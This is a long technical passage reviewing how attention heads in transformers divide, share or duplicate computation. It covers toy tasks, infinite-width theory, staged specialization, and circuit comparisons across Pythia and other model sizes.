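### Three heads for two tasks

A third head removes this limit. In the three-head model that He and colleagues examined, head 1 was negative for both tasks and head 2 was positive for both. Head 3 was negative for the first task and positive for the second. Its attention scales were negative for numbers 1 and 2, close to zero for 3 and 4, and positive for 5 and 6.

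Some made-up numbers with similar signs show how this works. Only their relative sizes matter.

| | Scale, numbers 1–2 | Scale, numbers 3–4 | Scale, numbers 5–6 | Output weight, label 1 | Output weight, label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For label 1, the total weight on numbers 1 and 2 is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. The same sum gives 3 for numbers 3 and 4, and 0 for numbers 5 and 6. For label 2, the totals for the same three pairs are 0, 3 and 3. Each column of output weights adds up to zero. After rescaling, the layer therefore takes a separate gradient step for each task, using the right four inputs, although no head is dedicated to either task.

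Removing head 3 would damage both predictions. The totals for label 1 would become 2, 3 and 1, those for label 2 would become 1, 3 and 2, and the average labels would no longer cancel. In the four-head model, removing a head would damage the prediction for only one label. Comparing the two models by ablation would therefore reveal very different heads, even though the models make nearly the same predictions.

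The numbers in the table are one choice among infinitely many. Any output weights work if they sum to zero for each label and aren't proportional between the two labels, because suitable attention scales then exist. This may be why He and colleagues found that the three-head pattern varied between training runs.

He and colleagues report that with at least 2*N* heads for *N* tasks, the heads form a separate group of two or more for each task. With more than two but fewer than 2*N*, heads serve several tasks. The paper's introduction instead places sharing where tasks outnumber heads, which doesn't fit its own experiment with three heads and two tasks. He and colleagues tested only *N* = 2, and for larger *N*, behavior between two and 2*N* heads probably varies with the number of heads. Since the output weights must add up to zero, *H* heads can supply at most *H* − 1 independent mixes of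 inputs. Ten tasks that each need their own mix would therefore require at least 11 heads, but not the 20 needed to give each task a pair.

In this experiment, adding a third head lets the model use different inputs for each task, which it couldn't do with two. Adding a fourth only changes how the computation is divided among the heads.

### One hidden process and its attention pattern

In regression, training produced the separate arrangement once there were enough heads. A prediction task whose correct computation is also known and also splits into independent parts shows that this separation isn't guaranteed.

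*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives the computation for one part. They trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and otherwise stays, then emits a symbol that gives a clue to its state. To predict the next symbol, the model needs to estimate the probability of each state.

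Clues lose value with age at a fixed rate. If a state has probability *p* now, its probability one step later is

$$p' = (1-2x)\,p + x\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac13 = (1-3x)\left(p - \tfrac13\right)$$

Each step multiplies the departure from one third by 1 − 3*x*. For *x* = 0.15, a clue retains 55% of its effect after one step, 30% after two and 17% after three. The trained head's attention fell off with distance at the same rate and hardly depended on which symbols appeared. The head sums a separate correction from each past symbol, and the MLP converts the total into the correct probabilities.

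If *x* is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative. The process then tends to leave its current state, so a sign of state A is evidence against A one step later and for A two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, and one-head models did worse on such sequences. In two-head models, the heads learned to write in opposite directions, like the opposite pair in regression. Neither head's attention alone matched the theory, but Piotrowski and colleagues recovered the predicted alternating pattern by multiplying each head's attention by the strength of what it wrote and subtracting one result from the other.

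### Independent parts in the same heads

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a transformer on five hidden processes run side by side. Three were of the kind just described, and two were of another kind that also has three dimensions. Each of the 432 possible combinations of the five symbols was a single token, with nothing to mark it as a combination. Tracking the processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, and each process had its own subspace at right angles to the others. Larger models, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

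*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) reports that a model can store the parts separately without using a separate head to update each one. Some heads specialize in one part, some combine with other heads to update one part, and some contribute to several parts. Which of these occurs depends on the processes' decay rates, the number of heads and the course of training.

The task constrains only the sum of what the heads write into each subspace. For example, if one process has a decay factor of 0.5 and another has −0.5, two heads can serve both if head P attends only to even distances and head Q only to odd ones.

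| Steps back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Head Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Process 1 needs P + Q | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Process 2 needs P − Q | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

Both heads write positively into the first process's subspace. In the second, head P writes positively and head Q negatively. With a third head, the model could use a separate head with a smooth decay for the first process and use P and Q only for the second. The computation would be the same, but the two-head model has no head with a smooth decay. If both processes had a factor of 0.5, one head could handle both by writing to both subspaces. The number of heads required therefore depends on how many different attention patterns the processes need, which may be fewer than the number of processes.

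*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a measure called effective subspace attention for such cases. It combines each head's attention with what the head writes into a given subspace. For heads whose writing strength doesn't change with position, a simple form of the idea is

$$a_f(d) = \sum_h s^h_f\, A^h(d)$$

Here $A^h(d)$ is head *h*'s attention *d* steps back, and $s^h_f$ is the signed strength with which it writes into the subspace of part *f*. In the example, $s$ is 1 for both heads in the first subspace. In the second subspace, it is 1 for the first head and −1 for the second, so the formula yields the last two rows of the table. The measure recovers the computation because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. If one head attends more to a position and another head's contribution offsets the change, the sum stays the same, even if each attention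 map becomes harder to read.

The measure requires knowing which subspace belongs to which part. Experimenters know this when they design the processes themselves, but in a language model they would first have to find the parts. The measure also doesn't explain how training arrives at a particular division of labor. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found that heads in a simplified model begin unspecialized and then align one after another with different hidden signals. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies a similar task, in which heads must find the one informative token in a sequence, and treats specialization as a transition that depends on the number of training samples. Two models with the same number of heads could therefore divide the work differently because one trained for longer or on more data.

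### Superposition among heads

Attention head superposition means that a model spreads more features over its heads than it has heads. In notes from January 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model with several "attentional features", each of which a single head could capture. When they trained a model with fewer heads than features, the arrangement of the features strongly resembled the superposition previously found in other small networks, where features share neurons.

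*Gated Attention Blocks* describes a small case with three features and two heads. Each head has one feature to itself, and the third exists only in how the two heads' outputs reinforce and cancel each other, so studying either head alone would miss it. To address this, the paper proposes training a new attention block to imitate the original, with a penalty that favors using few components at a time. On several artificial datasets, this block could separate features that the original had spread across heads.

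The two heads with reversed preference orders in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* are a less clear example. Two signal tokens, each numbered 1 to 4, can form ten unordered pairs, including repeats, and each pair has its own answer. The two heads therefore implement ten rules together, with no rule assigned to just one head. Their reversed orders ensure that one head or the other attends to each signal token.

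However, a shortage of heads didn't prevent a simpler solution, because one head of size 4 is enough for this task. Models with two heads of that size or larger still learned the reversed orders, so a head with several overlapping jobs doesn't prove that the model had too few heads. The regression models with four heads separated their tasks once they could, but these models didn't learn the simpler arrangement.

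### How much one head can do for two tasks

In the made-up table for the hidden processes, the two processes share heads without penalty because they need compatible attention patterns. But sharing one head carries a large penalty for the two tasks that Hsu and Xu studied, finding the smallest and largest numbers in a list.

The proof depends on how the head distributes its attention. If larger numbers receive more attention, the smallest number in a list has little influence on the head's output, and the classifier can detect it only if that number's value vector differs sharply from the others. If smaller numbers receive more attention, the same problem arises for the largest number. Irregular weights don't avoid this problem because, by a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any long sequence of different numbers contains a fairly long subsequence that only rises or only falls. Many value vectors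 must therefore differ sharply from one another, which isn't possible when they have few dimensions and few bits.

For lists of *n* numbers between 1 and *M*, the result is

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

where *d* is the value dimension, *p* the number of binary digits after the point and ℓ the maximum length of a value vector. Take lists of 20,001 numbers between 1 and 100 million. The right-hand side is 10,000. A head that finds only the minimum needs at most 148 dimensions with whole-number entries. At the same precision and vector length, a head that serves both tasks needs at least 2,172.

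Hsu and Xu's other bound concerns a single function, the parity of *n* bits. Here *n* is the number of input bits, not tasks. The layer can compute parity if and only if the readout's degree times the number of heads is at least *n*. With 12 bits, a linear readout needs 12 heads, a cubic readout needs four, and a readout of degree 12 needs one. The connection with multiple tasks is clearest for the XOR of two bits, where the layer has to supply both AND and OR at once. For other yes-or-no functions of bits, the same bound holds with *n* replaced by the function's threshold degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign always gives the right answer.

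Neither bound sets a general limit on the number of tasks per head. The first covers only two tasks and one head, and the second depends on the readout as much as on the number of heads.

### Comparing heads one by one

These cases show that looking for each of a small model's heads in a larger model is not a reliable way to compare the two. The three-head and four-head regression models take the same gradient steps, but no head in one corresponds to a head in the other. Comparing them head by head would suggest that they use different algorithms, when they only divide the same computation differently among their heads. For regression, the comparison should instead use the totals $w_{tj}$, which agree closely, and for the hidden processes it should use effective subspace attention.

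Researchers still commonly study transformers one head at a time, and in May 2026 Anthropic's researchers released a new tool for doing so, described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). Studying individual heads is useful for finding out what each one attends to, but matching heads between models is less reliable. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared language models trained independently from different starting weights. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs, while the residual stream, which holds the sum of all the heads' and layers' outputs, was comparatively stable. This is what one would expect if training constrains the sum more tightly than the individual heads, though similar residual streams don't prove that two models use the same algorithm.

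Conversely, similar attention maps can make different heads look like copies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined several heads in a language model that attend to the previous token. Their OV circuits read from subspaces that overlap about as little as random ones, so the heads carry different information from that token, and together they can move more of it than one head could. Even the head that one might call the previous-token head put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it probably served other functions as well.

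## What theory predicts when the number of heads becomes very large

The heads in a transformer layer have the same form, read the same residual stream and add to the same output, so any differences between them must come from their starting weights or develop during training. Theorists have studied when heads become different by analyzing layers with very many heads, layers with very large heads, and heads that start out almost the same.

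### Two identical heads stay identical

Suppose a layer reads two independent random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to output $2x_1 - x_2$. Head *h* puts a share $p_h$ of its attention on $x_1$ and the rest on $x_2$, then multiplies the average by an output weight $v_h$. An attention score $s_h$ sets the share, which rises from 0 to 1 as the score rises. The layer's errors in the two coefficients are

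$$e_1 = \sum_h v_h p_h - 2, \qquad e_2 = \sum_h v_h (1-p_h) + 1$$

and gradient descent on half the mean squared error pushes each head's two parameters by

$$\text{push on } v_h = -\bigl(p_h e_1 + (1-p_h)e_2\bigr), \qquad \text{push on } s_h = -v_h\,p_h(1-p_h)(e_1-e_2)$$

Each head's update depends only on its own parameters and on the errors, which both heads share. Two heads with the same parameters therefore get the same update and remain identical after the step. The same argument applies to every later step, and to other optimizers that compute a head's update from its past gradients.

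The table gives the pushes when both heads start with evenly divided attention.

| Start | Head | Output weight | Push on output weight | Push on attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Opposite | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The identical heads both shift their attention toward $x_1$. Training brings their combined output close to $2x_1$, half from each head, which has a mean squared error of 1. A single head could do just as well but no better, because it can't give the two numbers weights of opposite signs. The heads with opposite output weights shift their attention in opposite directions and can reach zero error. For example, one can read only $x_1$ with an output weight of 2 and the other only $x_2$ with an output weight of −1.

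The random choice of training examples can't make identical heads differ, because both heads process the same examples. Heads differ only if they start from different weights or if noise, such as dropout, affects each one separately. Real models start from random weights, so no two heads are exactly identical, but the differences may be too small to matter.

### Very large heads become copies

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, worked out what happens to these random differences as a transformer grows. They took the head size to infinity with the number of heads fixed, and separately took the number of heads to infinity with the head size fixed.

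An attention score is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the key and query. At the start of training, these products are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. If each entry of the key and query has variance 1 and the model divides the sum by the head size, the score has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d_{head}}$. That is 0.5 for a head of size 4, 0.125 for size 64 and about 0.03 for size 1,024. An infinitely large head therefore starts with every score at zero, whatever its particular weights.

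Bordelon and colleagues prove by induction over training time that such heads never diverge:

1. At the start, all scores are zero in every head. The similarities between different tokens' keys are also the same in every head, because they are averages over infinitely many random dimensions. The same holds for queries and values.
2. Suppose these quantities have matched across heads up to some point in training. The residual stream and its gradients have then responded in the same way to each head's starting weights.
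3. Those responses, together with averages over the whole layer, determine the next scores and similarities. These therefore match across heads too, and step 2 applies again.

The heads' weights still differ, but the layer's behavior depends on them only through these averages. All heads in a layer have the same attention matrix, and the layer acts like a single head. Such a layer could not contain the opposite pair from the regression task or the sum and difference heads from the name task. Different layers can still have different attention patterns, so an induction circuit, which needs only one head in each of two layers, remains possible.

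### The scaling behind the limits

The result depends on how the designer changes the other settings as the model grows. Bordelon and colleagues chose settings so that training changes the model's internal features by about the same amount at every scale. In the table, the width is the number of heads times the head size, *L* is the number of layers, and *a* is a constant between ½ and 1.

| Setting | How it scales |
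|---|---|
| Key–query product | Divided by the head size |
| Each layer's addition to the residual stream | Proportional to $L^{-a}$ |
| Final output | Divided by the width |
| Learning rate for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Proportional to width × $L^{2a-1}$ |
| Learning rate for Adam | Proportional to $L^{a-1}/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ |

Doubling the number of heads at a fixed head size doubles the SGD learning rate and divides the Adam learning rate by about 1.4. The exact theory covers only SGD, although transformers are most often trained with Adam. It also assumes that the number of training steps, the batch size and the sequence length stay fixed as the model grows.

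Ordinary transformers divide the key–query product by the square root of the head size. This gives the initial scores the same spread at every head size, so random differences between heads don't shrink. However, Bordelon and colleagues show that under SGD this scaling has no stable limit as head size goes to infinity. After two or more steps, the gradients grow without bound unless the initial key and query weights are smaller, and smaller weights make the initial scores vanish. Dividing by the square root can therefore preserve differences between heads in a finite model, but that model has no stable infinite counterpart.

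To test this, they trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-5M, a dataset of small images. The models had 16 heads per layer and varied in head size. After 2,500 steps, the variance of the attention scores across heads fell roughly with the square of the head size when the scores were divided by the head size, but didn't fall when they were divided by its square root. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues had earlier found that attention matrices also became nearly the same across heads and model sizes when the divisor was the head size.

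### Many heads of a fixed size stay different

If the head size stays fixed, adding heads doesn't remove the random differences between them. Bordelon and colleagues found that in the limit of infinitely many heads, each head's keys, queries, values and attention scores follow their own random course through training. The heads affect one another only through averages over the layer. Those averages stop being random, so the model's predictions no longer depend on the starting weights.

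In this limit, each new head is another draw from the same distribution of attention patterns, like another respondent in a survey. The heads' total becomes more predictable, but the individual heads don't. Two very wide models could make nearly the same predictions even if no head in one matched a particular head in the other.

The experiments on CIFAR-5M used two-layer models with heads of size 4. As the number of heads rose, the test loss generally fell and varied less between random starts. The infinite model is too large to compute, so Bordelon and colleagues approximated its predictions by averaging those of the widest models they had trained. Early in training, the squared difference from this average halved each time the number of heads doubled. After further training, the difference fell more slowly as heads were added, so the early rate may overstate how closely a fully trained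 model approaches the limit.

They also trained small language models on web text for 10,000 steps with Adam. The base model had four layers, each with eight heads of size 8, and they increased one dimension at a time.

| What increased | Divided by head size | Divided by its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | Loss improved | Similar improvement, slightly better |
| Head size | Improvement similar to that from more heads | Substantially larger improvement |
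| Number of layers | Little improvement | Little improvement |

Bordelon and colleagues attribute the advantage of the square-root divisor for large heads to head diversity. That fits their theory, but the divisor also changes how keys and queries learn, so diversity may not be the only cause. The models were also weak. With more heads, their loss seemed to level off at about 5, which means they typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 150. The similarities between different inputs' residual vectors were almost the same whether the model had large heads or many heads, so comparing only those similarities could miss a large difference in how alike the heads were.

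### Heads that separate in stages

The limit of infinite head size explains how heads can stay alike but not how they come to differ in finite models. Sagitova and colleagues studied this in a layer that has to find one informative token among noise tokens. The informative token contains a hidden mixture of several signals. Each head compares one learned vector with every token to get its attention scores, and the layer outputs the plain average of what the heads retrieve.

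If the signals have a nonzero average, all heads first align with that average, which takes a number of training sequences proportional to *D*, the length of the token vectors. The heads separate later, after a number of sequences proportional to $D \log D$. In one run with two heads and *D* = 10,000, one signal was constant and the other switched between positive and negative. Both heads began learning the constant signal at about time 1, in the theory's units, and began to differ on the switching signal at about time 10. If the signals average to zero, the first phase doesn't happen.

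The heads then pick up the remaining signals in order of how much they vary, from most to least. With an ordinary softmax, each head responds to a combination of signals rather than a single one. With two signals and four heads, the heads split two against two on the sign of the stronger signal, and then each pair splits on the sign of the weaker one, so the four heads cover the four combinations of signs. Sagitova and colleagues saw the same pattern with three signals and eight heads. The order in which signals appear during training therefore doesn't show which head will handle which signal.

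With eight heads and two signals, there are more heads than combinations, so some heads have to duplicate others. Random starting weights can divide the heads unevenly among the combinations at first, but misplaced heads can move to another combination later in training, and the final division is even.

Surplus heads aren't harmless here, because a softmax head always attends to something. Suppose a sequence has five tokens and the layer has two heads. One head puts all its attention on the informative token, while the other, tuned to the opposite sign, divides its attention equally among the four noise tokens. The averaged attention is 0.5 on the right token and 0.125 on each of the others. The model's error measure is the sum of the squared gaps between these weights and the ideal ones:

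$$(1-0.5)^2 + 4 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.31$$

The first head alone would have an error of zero. Giving each head a fixed output weight doesn't remove the error, because the head that should be inactive changes from one sequence to the next. Sagitova and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax attention can't eliminate the error when signals can take either sign in this way. They tested a variant that normalizes attention across all heads, so that heads with low scores contribute little. For a finite set of possible signals, the variant reached the lowest possible error with one head per signal, and adding more heads didn't reduce it. In regression, by contrast, a spare head can learn an output weight of zero and add no noise.

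### From copies to a division of labor

Heads can also separate while they learn which positions to read. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on sequences drawn from an alphabet of 50 symbols. The next symbol depended on the previous 12, which formed three groups of four, and each group had 1.7 times the influence of the next older one. The rule was the same in every sequence, unlike in the Markov chains in the earlier section, so the model could store it in its weights.

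One head per group is enough to solve the task, but the heads didn't divide it that way at first.

| Training step | Attention of the three heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even across positions |
| 60 | All mainly on the strongest group |
| 300 | Two on the strongest group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | One on each group |

Yüksel and colleagues describe a competitive phase, in which all the heads learn the same pattern, followed by a cooperative phase, in which they learn different ones. They analyzed a simpler regression version of the task, in which each group is a single position. If all *h* heads start identical, they end up as copies that each read the most important position and write 1/*h* of the required output.

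They also proved that if the heads start within a small distance ε of one another, they stay within $\epsilon e^{ct}$ at time *t*, where *c* is a constant that depends on the task and the starting weights. This bound holds until $t = \log(1/\epsilon)/2c$. If ε is 0.0001, for example, the heads are still within 0.01 of one another at that time. They may stay close for longer, and Yüksel and colleagues use separate equations for what happens when one head moves away from the others.

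The leaving head begins to write the second pattern while it still attends partly to the first position, so it also writes some of the second pattern from the wrong position. The other heads cancel this output by writing its opposite. Suppose the leaving head writes the second pattern at strength 1 but still has 30% of its attention on the first position. The two remaining heads then each write the second pattern at strength −0.15 from that position. They also take over the leaving head's share of the first pattern, so each goes from one-third strength to one-half. The cancellation fades as the leaving head's attention moves, and later another head leaves for the third pattern. Yüksel and colleagues found the same temporary negative weights in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. These weights are stronger evidence for their account than the stages alone, which other mechanisms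 could also produce.

Further experiments with the simplified transformer tested the symmetry argument directly. When all the heads started out identical, the model learned only the first pattern, then stopped improving. Small random differences between the heads let it keep learning, but it learned more slowly when the differences were smaller. When the three groups were equally important, the model still learned one pattern first and then the other two together.

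Transformers trained on fewer sequences also went through fewer stages of division, and one trained on 600 sequences gave very little attention to the least important group. Two models with the same number of heads could therefore contain different numbers of copies because one was trained on less data or for less time.

The two theories of staged learning differ on where surplus heads go. In the model that Sagitova and colleagues analyzed, surplus heads spread evenly over the sign combinations. In the equations of Yüksel and colleagues, heads that haven't moved to another pattern stay on the most important one, which suggests that spare heads would remain there as weak copies. One reason for the difference may be the output weights. If the layer averages its heads, it can strengthen a pattern only by assigning more heads to it, whereas a head with its own output weights can write at any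 strength. Yüksel and colleagues trained a four-head model on three groups, but the groups overlapped and allowed several solutions, so the experiment doesn't show clearly where a spare head goes.

### Predictions for a finite model

The staged theories suggest that very large heads may collapse only temporarily in a finite model. If the difference between two heads starts at about $1/\sqrt{d_{head}}$ and grows exponentially, the time it takes to grow large is proportional to the logarithm of the head size. Increasing the head size from 64 to 4,096 would only double this time. Bordelon and colleagues fix the number of training steps and then let the head size go to infinity, so the heads never have time to separate. A finite model trained for longer could begin with near-copies and end with heads that do different jobs.

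Adding heads at a fixed width makes each head smaller. If attention scores are divided by the head size, smaller heads also start with more varied scores. At width 512, the standard deviation of the starting scores is 0.125 with 8 heads of size 64 and 0.25 with 32 heads of size 16. The smaller heads should therefore separate sooner, leaving fewer near-copies early in training. This is only an extrapolation, because both limits let the total width grow. With the usual square-root divisor, the starting scores have the same spread for both head sizes.

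When the head size stays fixed and the width grows, the theory of infinitely many heads applies more directly. It predicts that extra heads eventually repeat kinds the layer already has, while the model's predictions converge. A small model may still lack a rare kind. If each head independently had a 5% chance of becoming a particular kind, a layer with 8 heads would have a 34% chance of containing at least one, and a layer with 64 heads would have a 96% chance. Heads in a small layer aren't really independent, but the example shows how extra heads could make a new algorithm available when a layer has few heads, then only add copies as the number grows. In the regression task, for instance, going from one head to two changed the algorithm, while going from two to four did not.

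The theories cover much less of what happens between layers. Bordelon and colleagues allow any number of layers and show that depth can prevent attention from learning. If head size and depth both go to infinity and each layer's contribution shrinks with the square root of the depth, all attention scores stay at zero and the heads only average their inputs. If the contribution shrinks in proportion to the depth, attention can learn. But their equations describe averages over heads and don't identify the circuits that heads in different layers form.

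The proofs about staged learning concern a single layer. Yüksel and colleagues observed similar stages in two-layer transformers, but on a task that didn't require composition. In an induction circuit, the induction head and the previous-token head each can't learn much until the other works, and neither theory of staged learning includes that dependence. The evidence from natural language is also limited to the small models trained on web text. Bordelon and colleagues reported losses and similarities between residual vectors for these models, but did not examine what the individual heads did.

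## The same tasks in pretrained language models of different sizes

Most of the evidence so far comes from theory or from models built for one small task. Researchers can run a rougher test on language models trained on ordinary text by looking for the same circuit in a small model and a large one from the same family. The most convenient family is Pythia, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text.

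### Finding the name in larger Pythia models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of circuits across model sizes. It covers Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and four tasks: finding the right name, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a year so that a war ends after it starts, and choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject.

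They paired every prompt with a changed version that had a different answer, such as the name sentence with Mary instead of John handing over the drink. They used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a single connection between two components carried its value from the changed prompt. This method, edge attribution patching, scores all the connections at once, whereas path patching needs a separate run for each. Starting with the highest-scoring connections, they searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance when every other connection carried its value from the changed prompt.

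The 70-million-parameter model never learned the name task. In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the steps matched those in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. To check each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the damage from ablating one group of heads by the damage from ablating every head that could affect the same destination. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, which name movers share with copy-suppression heads. The ratios also stayed stable through training, even when individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover suddenly lost that role after about 30 billion tokens, but the model maintained its performance.

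The circuit differs slightly between model sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model it has no duplicate-token heads, so only induction heads detect the repeated name, while the larger models use both kinds.

Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is about to predict and lower those words' logits. In GPT-2 small they lower the correct name's logit, which hurts performance. In Pythia both names are already likely when these heads act, and they mostly lower the wrong one, which has appeared more often. The toy model with two heads in one layer also raised both names and lowered the repeated one, but in a single step. GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M both have 144 heads, so head count can't explain why they use these heads differently.

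### Circuit size and model size

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of heads and MLP blocks in each circuit over training and correlated it with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Only the year task's correlation is statistically significant, because Pythia has six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81.

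"Circuit size" can also mean either the number of components an experimenter must keep to preserve the behavior or the number they must remove to break it. If ten heads form a chain in which each needs the one before, it takes all ten to preserve the behavior, but removing one breaks it. These numbers are reversed if each of the ten heads can do the whole job alone. Measuring the lead in logits instead of accuracy makes this difference smaller, because keeping 80% of the lead from ten equal copies means keeping eight of them. Tigges and colleagues measured what was needed to preserve the lead on the name and pronoun tasks, so their larger circuits could contain more copies, more split roles or more steps.

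Model size isn't a good stand-in for head count either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) list the dimensions of five Pythia models and extract circuits from each. Their task is a longer version of induction. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it has to produce the target. They used an algorithm called ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The last column of the table gives the number of connections ACDC kept, calculated as the share kept times the number available.

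| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Residual width | Head size | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 | 64 | about 410 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 64 | about 1,410 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 64 | about 3,550 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 256 | about 910 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 | 128 | about 2,260 |

The 1B model has fewer heads than the 160M model, and it has the second-smallest circuit. Across the five models, the number of connections kept has a correlation of about 0.92 with the total number of heads and only 0.21 with the number of parameters. The method partly builds in the correlation with head count, which weakens it as evidence that circuits grow with the number of heads. A model with more heads has many more possible connections, and Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model. Moving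 to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between the 410M and 1.4B models.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

The extra connections may not do anything distinctive. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits in total, using words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed set. Within each model, circuits from different bands contained different connections, which could suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

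To test this, they started with the connections that all five circuits of a model shared and added those found for only one band. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the added connections came from. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M. Almost all of the standard induction route, from previous-token heads to induction heads, was among the connections that all bands shared. The band-specific connections came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

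The method can also find real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to recall a memorized answer under another. Ablation showed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the method detected the difference in all six.

ACDC's extractions were less repeatable in larger models. Two circuits extracted from the same model, using different words from the same frequency band, shared 80% of their combined connections at 70M parameters but only 39% at 1.4B. ACDC seems to pick one of many sets of connections that could each perform the task, with more such sets in larger models. Because circuits from a single model can differ this much, a difference between two models' circuits is weak evidence that their algorithms differ. Makou and colleagues compared circuits only within each model, so their "one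 mechanism" means one for all word frequencies, not necessarily for all model sizes. The evidence for a mechanism shared across sizes is that the induction route appears in all of them.

### Three to eleven induction heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted heads instead of connections. Each test sequence contained 256 tokens, mostly random filler, with a pair A B somewhere in the middle and a second A later. Xu classed a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as it would under uniform attention. To test whether these heads mattered, Xu zeroed them and compared the damage with that from zeroing random heads in the same layers.

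The models ranged from a 124-million-parameter copy of the GPT-2 design to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each token passes through only some of OLMoE's feed-forward blocks, so it uses about 1 billion of those parameters.

| Model | Total heads | Induction heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 144 | 3 to 6 | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
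| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE, 1B active | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that the circuit stays small and grows more slowly than the number of heads. When the models are ordered by parameters, the number of heads in the circuit looks almost constant apart from one value of 11. But Pythia 410M has three times as many heads as Pythia 1B, and the circuit uses a similar share of them in both models. This is the only comparison here within one family, and it fits a circuit that grows roughly in proportion to head count. The slower growth appears only when the comparison includes the OLMo models, which have different training data and a different architecture.

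The counts also depend on the cutoff. Pythia 1B has three induction heads at a cutoff of 50 times the attention an even spread would give, six at 30 times, and eleven, or 8.6% of its heads, at 10 times. Removing all eleven took its accuracy to zero, while removing only the three that met the cutoff of 50 left 6% of its accuracy. In OLMo 1B, two very selective heads accounted for nearly the whole effect, and lowering the cutoff made almost no difference.

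The scores were also very low before any ablation. On random sequences with a single earlier match, the three 1B-class models predicted the right token only 1% to 5% of the time. In Pythia 1B, which normally scored 4.05%, removing random sets of heads from the same layers gave scores from 0.65% to 36%. Removing the induction heads lowered the score more than any of the random sets did, so the induction heads probably matter, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. For OLMoE, Xu also tested ordinary text at places where the next word had appeared before. Removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

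These models seem to perform the same sequence of operations. In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu also found eight or nine strong previous-token heads, and removing them reduced induction to between 0% and 0.3%. Both steps of the standard induction circuit are therefore necessary in all three models.

Pythia 410M has more induction heads than the 124M model, but each is weaker. Its most selective head attended to the correct token 203 times as strongly as uniform attention would, compared with 681 times in the 124M model. Accuracy fell from 3.7% to 0.85% with three heads removed, to 0.1% with eight removed, and to zero with all eleven removed. The task is therefore spread over more heads, but these ablations can't show whether the heads duplicate one another or supply different parts of the answer.

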